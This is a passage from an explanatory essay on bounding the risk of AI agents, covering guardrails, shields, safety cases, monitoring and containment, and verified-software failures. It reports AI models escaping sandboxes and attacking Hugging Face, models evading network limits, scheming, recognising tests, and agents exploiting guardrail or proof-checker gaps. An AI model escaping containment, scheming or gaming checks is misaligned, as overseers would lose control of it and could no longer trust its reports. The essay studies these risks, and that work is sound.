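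More caution must also never increase the damage. A lower cutoff could do so if it gives technicians so many tasks that they start to rush. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the actual risk can be almost as high as the largest possible loss, whatever limit the user chose.

### Measuring how far a new policy may go

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) combines the quantilizer's idea of staying near a trusted policy with limits set from data. The method starts with a safe policy and a new one trained to perform better. For each action, it takes the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent behaves like the safe policy when β is small and like the new one when β is large.

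To choose β, they raise it gradually and estimate the risk at each value from the safe policy's record, weighting past results as in importance sampling. They add an allowance for the unknown next case and stop before the estimate exceeds the user's limit α. The result is a bound of

α + max(α, *B* − α) × ε,

where *B* is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much, in relative terms, replacing one past case would change the chosen β.

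This works best for common, tolerable failures. In an experiment with artificial sequences that imitate the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of an uncontrolled model's proposals became unusable. Limits above 60% kept this share down and slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, on choosing training data, the method kept violations to 20%. But if the hospital sets α to 10⁻⁸ and *B* is 1, the second term is almost exactly ε. Then ε would have to be far below 10⁻⁸, so replacing one past case could hardly change β.

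Computing the weights exactly takes too long, so Prinster and colleagues also had to approximate them, and the proof does not cover approximate weights. The bound applies to an average over situations, so it does not show that the agent is safe in any particular situation.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also be cautious because it is unsure how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that assigns a probability to each of many world models and updates those probabilities as it learns. The agent selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a fixed total, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

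Suppose the hospital's agent has to deal with some old log files and holds three theories about them:

| Theory | Probability | Value of deleting the files | Value of compressing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the files | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| They contain the only copy of an encryption key | 28% | 0 | 0.6 |
| The compression program is faulty and destroys records | 2% | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average would delete the files, because deleting is worth 0.648 on average and compressing 0.588. An agent that is 95% pessimistic considers the top two theories, which cover 98% of its belief. Deleting could be worth 0, while compressing is worth 0.6 under both, so it compresses. An agent that is 99% pessimistic also considers the third theory. Both actions could then be worth 0, so it hands the decision to a mentor, such as a technician. It may also defer to the mentor when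 the mentor seems likely to achieve much more than its own pessimistic plan would.

Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. With a suitable level of pessimism, designers can make the probability that the agent is the first to cause such an event, at any point in its lifetime, as low as they choose, and they do not have to describe the event. But if a technician once loses a record while acting for the agent, the theorem no longer protects against losing another.

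The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by including every model that a computer could, in a certain sense, simulate, but no practical machine could then calculate the probabilities. They also note that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in earlier experiments.

### Letting the most worrying theory decide

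Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use similar reasoning in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to build a guardrail that checks another agent's actions. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which member is right, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper bound. The guardrail blocks an action if this bound is above a threshold.

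The guardrail can ignore theories that the evidence has made very unlikely, but it must not drop the true one. Bengio and colleagues order the theories from most to least probable and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

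The proof uses a supermartingale, as did the earlier bound on losing every copy of the archive. This one is 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. Its expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability therefore always stays above δ times its initial value.

For example, if the true theory started with a probability of one in a million and the hospital accepts δ = 1%, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. The guardrail would then have to consider theories with probabilities as low as about one in 100 million. Any such theory that predicts a disaster can block an action, so the agent might be able to do very little. Nobody knows the true theory's initial probability, and there is no bound if the true theory is not on the list.

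Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. The rewards depended on a hidden rule, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves for each guardrail. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. In between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averaged over all the theories. The game had at most 1,024 possible rules, so a computer could calculate every probability exactly, which it couldn't do for a hospital.

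The set of plausible theories also gives some protection against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when records are lost and another predicts when the log reports a loss. Their predictions match until someone interferes with the log, so no earlier evidence can distinguish them. A guardrail that keeps both theories can block an action that would falsify the log, if at least one of them classifies doing so as harm.

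Bengio's organisation LawZero is trying to develop this approach under the name Scientist AI. A Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, and it could judge the actions of a less trusted agent. It would need to estimate the probabilities quickly, and Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do this. But their theorem assumes correct probabilities, and a network will make errors. An agent rewarded for getting its actions approved might learn to find those errors, so the guardrail could fail most often on the actions that matter most.

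*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a form of pessimism that takes much less computation. A language model writes several answers, and a second model scores them. The method subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that are unlike the language model's usual ones, then picks the answer with the highest resulting score. It needs no list of theories, but it works only if the penalty is large for the answers that the scoring model overrates.

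### Blocking actions that a model marks as unsafe

A shield is a filter, of the kind Jilk described, that replaces any unsafe action before the agent carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to generate shields automatically from a precise rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. The shield does not depend on how the agent works inside, so it can filter the actions of a neural network that nobody understands.

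Suppose the rule is that at least one copy of the archive must always survive. In the model, at most one disk fails each night, and the agent can replace a lost copy the next day. The shield blocks any command that would leave fewer than two copies at nightfall. A single copy does not yet break the rule, but that night's failure could destroy it. As long as the model is right and the hospital starts with at least two copies, the archive will never be lost. If a power surge can destroy two disks at once, the guarantee fails.

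Rules can also cover several steps. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of never choosing a certain action three times in a row. A shield can enforce this rule by remembering the last two actions and choosing a different action when the agent would otherwise repeat the restricted one a third time.

According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the method's main drawback is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. In the paper's experiments, shielding usually did not make agents less capable, and in most cases they learned better with it. Unlike a quantilizer, which restricts an agent everywhere, a shield restricts it only near danger. A shield is probably the best of these designs for the hospital's backup store, where the dangerous commands are few and well understood. It would be little help if records were corrupted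 gradually in a way that its model cannot represent.

### Small risks over a long run

The designs do not all limit the same quantity, so the hospital cannot compare their figures directly.

| Design | What it bounds | Per action or in total | Main assumption | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Expected harm, at most 1/*q* times the base level | Per choice, which may be an action or a whole plan | The base level is known and low | The agent rarely finds unusual solutions |
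| Conformal risk control | Average loss on the next case | Per case | New cases are exchangeable with past ones | Technicians take over the tasks above the cutoff |
| Pessimistic agent | Chance of ever being first to cause a new kind of event | In total | The true world is among its models | It asks for help often at first and avoids novelty |
| Bayesian guardrail | Probability of harm from each action it allows | Per action, plus a single chance δ of losing the true theory | The true theory is on the list and its initial probability is not too low | It may block nearly everything |
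| Shield | Whether the system ever enters a forbidden state | In total, within the model | The model includes every relevant danger | It blocks some actions near danger |

Limiting the risk of each action can still allow a large total risk. Bengio and colleagues found that many explosions occurred even when a guardrail used the true theory, if it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of causing one. If every move carried that chance, the probability of an explosion within 25 moves would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

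The hospital's limit of 10⁻⁸ per task already allows for a million tasks a year. If each task takes 50 commands and the guardrail checks each one, the limit per command has to be 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a Bayesian guardrail, the hospital must also reserve part of its budget for δ. It could allow 0.5% for losing the true theory and 0.5% for the year's commands, which halves the limit per command to 10⁻¹⁰.

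A fixed limit per command leaves some of the year's risk allowance unused, because most commands are much safer than the limit. The agent could instead keep a running total of the risk bounds for its commands and stop before the total reaches the allowance. It could then use most of the allowance on the few risky commands, such as those that replace encryption keys. This requires a bound that is valid for each command in its own circumstances. Conformal risk control does not provide one, because it limits only the average risk over cases.

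Stopping or asking for help has its own risks. Suppose the agent hands 1% of its tasks, or 10,000 a year, to technicians. At ten minutes each, these tasks would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the technicians permanently lose a record in one out of every 100,000 such tasks, the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 9.5%. The hospital would then exceed its 1% target even if the agent never lost a record itself.

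## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The hospital has tests that put an upper bound on how often the agent deletes records, a proof about what the agent's account may do to the backup store, and trial restores that show how often the backups work. None of these alone shows that the chance of permanently losing records is at most 1% a year, so somebody has to explain how they combine. Engineers do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context.

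### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts from one top claim, which for the hospital is that the agent stays within the 1% target. The writers divide this into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test, a proof or an inspection to support it. They also record what each piece of evidence assumes and which doubts they have not resolved. The part of the hospital's case that deals with deletion might look like this:

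| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes records from the main disk in at most one task in a million | 3 million test tasks without a deletion | Next year's tasks resemble the test tasks | The agent may have recognised some of the tests |
| After a deletion, the backups fail at most once in 1,000 times | 3,000 trial restores without a failure | Whatever caused the deletion leaves the backups alone | The agent and the backup system may share a password |

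The sub-claims also need an argument that connects them to the top claim. In this case, a deletion becomes a permanent loss only if the backups also fail, so the hospital can multiply the two rates if the failures are independent. Writers often draw these connections as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links the top claim to its sub-claims and the sub-claims to evidence. GSN also has symbols for unfinished branches and for points where the writers state their confidence.

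Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case template for linking evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without arguing why the evidence supports it. For example, a model's failure in 50 hacking exercises supports the claim only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the testers got the model to do its best. Writing these assumptions into the safety case lets readers dispute them.

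### When safeguards fail together

If the failures are independent, the hospital's rate of permanent loss is

10⁻⁶ × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁹ per task,

or about a 0.1% chance of a loss in a year. This is ten times better than the target.

Now suppose that one administrator's password controls both the main disk and the backup system. The agent sometimes works with this password, and in 10% of the cases in which it deletes records, it also disables the backups. The rate of permanent loss is then about

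10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷ per task,

which means about a 10% chance of a loss in a year, ten times the target. The proof about file permissions doesn't help, because it covers only the agent's own account, and the administrator's password gives access to much more.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. It is hard to notice because each safeguard can pass its own tests. The agent still deletes records only once in a million tasks, and the backups still work in 999 out of 1,000 trial restores, because nobody misuses the password during a trial. The mistake is multiplying the two figures. The separately written programs that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed had the same problem.

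The following formula includes both kinds of backup failure. Let *c* be the share of deletions in which the shared password disables the backups, and let *b* be the chance that the backups fail for some other reason. Then

loss rate = 10⁻⁶ × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*).

The hospital can use it to compare possible improvements:

| Change | *c* | *b* | Chance of loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.6% |
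| Much more reliable backups | 10% | 1 in 1 million | 9.5% |
| A second backup system with the same password | 10% | 1 in 1 million | 9.5% |
| Separate passwords that reduce *c* to 1% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Separate passwords that reduce *c* to 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |

Improving the backups or adding a second backup system makes almost no difference as long as the same password controls everything. To meet the target, the hospital has to reduce *c* from 10% to about 0.9%. Using two different passwords may not be enough, because the safeguards still share a cause of failure if the second password is in a file that the agent can read, or if one administrator account can reset both.

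The hospital can test whether the separation works by deleting records on a copy of its system and then trying to restore them. By the rule of three, 300 deletions with no failed restore support a limit of 1% on the chance that the backups fail after a deletion, for whatever reason. Together with the 3 million clean test tasks, this gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ × 1% = 10⁻⁸ per task, which is the hospital's target. Testing the whole system at once would have taken 300 million tasks to support the same limit.

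This saving lowers confidence in the combined limit to 90%, because each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident, the hospital needs 97.5% confidence in each part, which takes about 3.7 million tasks and 370 deletions. The staged deletions also have to resemble the real ones. If testers always delete records from an ordinary account, while the agent mostly does so when it has the administrator's password, thousands of successful restores would show little about whether the agent's deletions can be reversed.

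Gradual corruption needs its own branch of the safety case. The nightly backup copies the damage, so *c* is close to 100% and the backups provide almost no protection.

### From nuclear plants to frontier models

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Aviation, car making and healthcare also use them, and by 2014 about three quarters of UK military aircraft had one written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In these industries, engineers begin the safety case when development starts and update it until the system is retired.

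Two papers brought the idea to frontier AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer and colleagues proposed ways for developers to argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

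Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then worked with others on templates for particular arguments. One is the inability argument, that a model could not cause the harm even if it tried. Another is the control argument, that safeguards would stop a model that did try. The hospital can't use an inability argument for its main disk, because the agent has to delete files there to do its job. It could use one for a backup disk that the agent can't reach.

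Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, think this research uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They mainly object that it concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model. Developers then argue that the model is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. By contrast, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests without a crash are only part of the evidence.

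If the hospital starts its safety case after buying the agent, it may spend months measuring how often the agent deletes records and never ask who controls the backups. Starting during system design means it can ask what the agent and the backups have in common, such as the shared password, while separating the passwords still takes very little work.

Feakins and colleagues also disagree with a suggestion by researchers at the UK institute that arguments about an organisation's culture are relevant only for less capable systems. They think a good safety culture may matter more for very capable systems, because these are harder to understand. A careless organisation could also cause several safeguards to fail together, since the same people build the sandbox, write the tests and respond to the alarms.

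Their own example of an AI safety case covers development, deployment and the period after it, but its top claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". That claim includes no probability, so a reader cannot tell how much risk would be acceptable. They also cite research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reduced the rate of scheming (secretly working against the developer's intentions) from over 10% to under 1%. This is a large improvement, but a developer cannot calculate a yearly risk from it without knowing how often similar situations arise in real use and how often scheming would do harm. If the hospital's agent schemed in 1% of its tasks, it would do so 10,000 times a year.

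### An assumption about isolation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how an argument can fail when it depends too heavily on one assumption. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards so that security tests would measure their full ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that escaped also compromised parts of the company's own research systems, and nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

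A safety case for these tests would have had to include a claim such as "the models cannot affect anything outside the test environment". With other safeguards reduced, most of the protection depended on this claim. A model that is good at cyberattacks is more dangerous outside a sandbox and also more likely to find a way out, so the models' abilities made the claim less likely to be true. Evidence that a sandbox had held weaker models would therefore be a poor guide to whether it could hold these.

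Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI introduced stricter controls in August, including stronger network isolation and continuous security testing. On 20 September a model in training still got around the network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted work on its most capable models as a result. The company also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it could not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. It now keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet and separates them with several layers of isolation.

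Multiple layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If a sandbox and a network boundary each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same attempt once in 10,000. If half of the sandbox's failures come from a wrong setting that also opens the network boundary, both fail on the same attempt about once in 200.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

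On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the safety cases it wants to require before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

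Under the guidelines, a safety case has to cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training** should make the model less likely to misbehave. For example, OpenAI wants to repair training tasks in which a model can get a high score by cheating, and to track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- **Containment** should limit what a misbehaving model can reach. Testers use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandbox and look for gaps.
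- **Monitoring** should detect misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes in detail how people are supposed to use these cases. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each one, and any of them can veto the training run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must begin its plan for pausing every affected run. People often stop checking a safety case's assumptions once it is approved, and this requirement addresses that weakness.

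The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, and not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI gave a broader account on 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes four layers of protection for research, internal use and public release. Each layer depends on an assumption that outsiders would need particular evidence to check:

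| Layer | What has to be true | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Model alignment | Good behaviour in tests continues in real work | Test results, and how often the model recognised a test |
| Sandboxing | The model cannot find a gap in the isolation | Results of attempts to break out, including the successful ones |
| Blocking safeguards | They recognise a harmful action before it takes effect | The share of known harmful actions that they miss |
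| Monitoring | Someone, or some program, responds before the harm is done | The time from a harmful action to an effective stop |

The balance between these layers changes as a model moves from research to use. OpenAI's employees can give an internally used model access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. Isolation then protects much less, and the company relies more on alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A safety case for a model in a sandbox therefore can't simply be reused when employees start working with that model.

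In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop a research job from getting any more output from a model. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that it does this within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop, and that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. If Control Room goes down, it refuses all requests, so the models stop instead of running unsupervised. This wouldn't help if a fault made Control Room keep approving a job it should have stopped.

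The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or program decides to intervene. The monitoring system OpenAI described in August was designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. The hospital's agent would complete about 57 tasks in 30 minutes. A safety case would need to account for the whole delay between the harmful action and the stop, and for the share of harmful actions that nobody detects.

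Outsiders cannot do the hospital's calculation for OpenAI's models because they lack a failure rate for each layer and evidence about which layers fail together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no maximum probability of harm, and the press accounts of its September guidelines mention none. Even when the company publishes numbers, others may be unable to check them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI released figures on how well its models predict text, as a possible common measure of progress, but that they come from internal code and third parties cannot verify them. In the same proposal, OpenAI suggested that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, but it left open who would enforce this.

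Anthropic's published risk reports rate risks in words such as "very low" and "low". This may be more honest than giving a precise number that nobody can support, but outsiders cannot check the ratings against a numerical target, and nobody can multiply a "low" chance of deletion by a "low" chance of backup failure. Anthropic could make its ratings much more useful by giving a range of probabilities for each word and listing the assumptions that would change the rating if they were false.

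### Cases written to persuade

The main objection to safety cases is that people write them to persuade. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to look for evidence that it is safe and to stop looking once the argument seems convincing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence about risk. He recommended risk reports instead, which a developer can write without concluding that the risk is acceptable.

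Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to confirm a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues cite Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to badly made safety cases. In their view, a good safety case records the work of finding and reducing risks from the start of development, so the evidence comes before the conclusion.

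This is a fair answer in principle, but a developer who starts earlier still has an interest in the result. The hospital's vendor could start on the first day of development and still prefer not to ask about the shared password, so someone else has to be able to examine the case.

OpenAI has begun to allow this. In November 2026 it signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

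The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not lead models to attempt it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims could serve as sub-claims in a safety case, but they are not independent. The evidence that models have made no attempts comes largely from monitoring. If monitors cannot detect the reasoning behind an attempt, a clean record of internal use and a clean test both become much weaker evidence. One hidden flaw could therefore undermine three of the four claims. Apollo would be most useful if it examined detection first and then used the result to decide how much weight to give the other evidence.

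The reviewers also face restrictions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to tell readers when these restrictions limit its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

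Outside reviewers depend on insiders who can speak freely. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, says that OpenAI dismissed the three abruptly and that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. All three worked on safety, and Wang helped lead the company's safety-case programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but if it is right about the effect on their colleagues, reviewers may not hear about the problems that a safety case leaves out.

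Another reply to the objection is to have someone argue against the safety case. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a person from outside the training team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must then respond. This is better than asking three leaders to review the same document. If the document describes a flaw and each leader independently has a 10% chance of overlooking it, all three will overlook it only once in 1,000 times. But if the document never mentions the flaw, they will probably all miss it.

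Clymer and colleagues had suggested something similar. They proposed that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. The ministry's reasons are worth studying, but neither point shows that a written dissent fails as an addition to a safety case.

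A dissent can still miss dangers that nobody has thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers the guidelines far better than current practice but worries about safety work based on listing risks. He doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. The hospital could likewise record every attempt by the agent to use the administrator's password, since these attempts would reveal the shared cause long before any records were lost.

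The best person to write the dissent might be a backup engineer from another company, whom the hospital's managers pay to find a way for both safeguards to fail at once. The chance of a loss is 0.1% a year in the vendor's safety case and 10% in the engineer's dissent. The figures differ only because of one assumption about a password, so the managers know to check that assumption before they accept either figure.

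## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

The vendor's safety case puts the hospital's chance of permanently losing records at 0.1% a year. This figure is right only if the safety case contains no serious mistake. Even if the managers settle the dispute about the shared password, there may be another mistake that neither the vendor nor the backup engineer has noticed.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a formula that takes this into account:

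P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed).

A safety report estimates only the first of these four probabilities. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Under the same assumptions, the total would still be one in a million if the report had called a catastrophe impossible.

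Suppose the hospital's managers think there is a 5% chance that the safety case is flawed, and that the yearly risk would then be 20%. The total is

0.1% × 95% + 20% × 5% = 0.095% + 1% ≈ 1.1%,

which is above the 1% target. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

| Change | Chance of a flaw | Yearly risk if sound | Yearly risk if flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.1% | 20% | 1.10% |
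| A proof that makes the claimed risk 100 times smaller | 5% | 0.001% | 20% | 1.00% |
| A review that removes half the chance of a flaw | 2.5% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.60% |
| A disconnected backup disk that limits the damage | 5% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.20% |

The stronger proof still leaves the total slightly above the target, because it changes only the smaller term. The managers gain much more by looking for mistakes or by reducing the damage a mistake would do.

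If 1,000 hospitals rely on the same safety case, they will lose records about once a year between them if it is sound, and about 200 times a year if it is flawed. The average of 11 is far from both outcomes. Experience gradually shows whether the safety case is sound. After one hospital goes a year without a loss, the chance of a flaw falls from 5% to 4%, and that hospital's risk for the following year falls to 0.9%.

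### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. The theory is general background knowledge, the model applies it to the problem, and the calculation gets a number out of the model.

| Part | A historical failure | A possible failure at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating | Disks lose data through a physical effect that nobody has discovered |
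| Model | The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction of lithium-7 | The model leaves out a shared password |
| Calculation | NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones | Someone enters a yearly rate where the formula needs a rate per task |

The theory and the model only have to be accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for predicting the path of an asteroid but not for describing electrons in an atom. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

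P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

Multiplying 99%, 97% and 99% gives about 95%, which leaves the 5% chance of a flaw. A machine-checked proof mainly protects against calculation errors. If it removed all of them, the chance of a flaw would fall to 4% and the hospital's total risk to 0.9%, even if the claimed risk stayed at 0.1%.

Ord and colleagues apply their method to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and stars still exist. From this they calculated a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each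 step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

The argument did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because observers would always find that their own planet had survived, even in a universe where such disasters were common. They corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year.

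The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. But suppose there is a one in a billion chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it is. Together these give a risk of 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰, so the original figure adds almost nothing to the total risk.

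Ord and colleagues then worked backwards from an acceptable loss. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, the second term of the formula must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would need to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such confidence without a further argument, and concluded that the assessment of the collider's safety should not end with its safety report.

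### How often careful arguments fail

Verified software provides some of the best evidence, because its authors took unusual care and other people can look for the mistakes that remain. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

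- Eleven were in or around the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disks. For example, one server assumed that it would always receive a request in one piece, and crashed when it didn't.
- Three were in the verification tools. One tool misread the output after a crash and reported that every program had passed, including programs that were obviously wrong.
- Two were in specifications. The researchers changed seven lines of one system so that it could carry out the same request twice, and it still passed verification.

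They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves. Mature systems without proofs often have protocol bugs.

Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, show the contrast just as clearly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, fed random programs to several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid program. CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, had six such errors in a part the proof did not cover. They found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage of translation after six years of processor time, though all the other compilers had bugs in that stage.

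Recent cases mostly fit this pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. In 105 million runs, an AI-directed search found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs, and a way to crash lean-zip through an unverified file reader.

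However, the verified parts sometimes contain errors too. In February, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library that his company maintains. An older library, HACL*, had needed two corrections to its specifications in nine years. By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Kobeissi's paper is a preprint, but its examples are specific enough for others to check.

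Even the small program that checks proofs can be wrong. On 28 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, accept a proof of any statement (Lean, 2026). According to a post-mortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had used the bug three days earlier to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

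Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different problem, outside the kernel. One text-handling function gave an empty result in Lean's logic but a non-empty one in the compiled program. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. The proof worked only because it used an option that relies on the compiler being correct, and a command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed this. An AI that searches for proofs could find such gaps without intending to cheat, if developers reward it for every proof that the checker accepts.

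Proofs that only people have checked fail more often, though nobody has good statistics. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes, including a remark by Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of mathematical reviews, that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for his collected works, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems.

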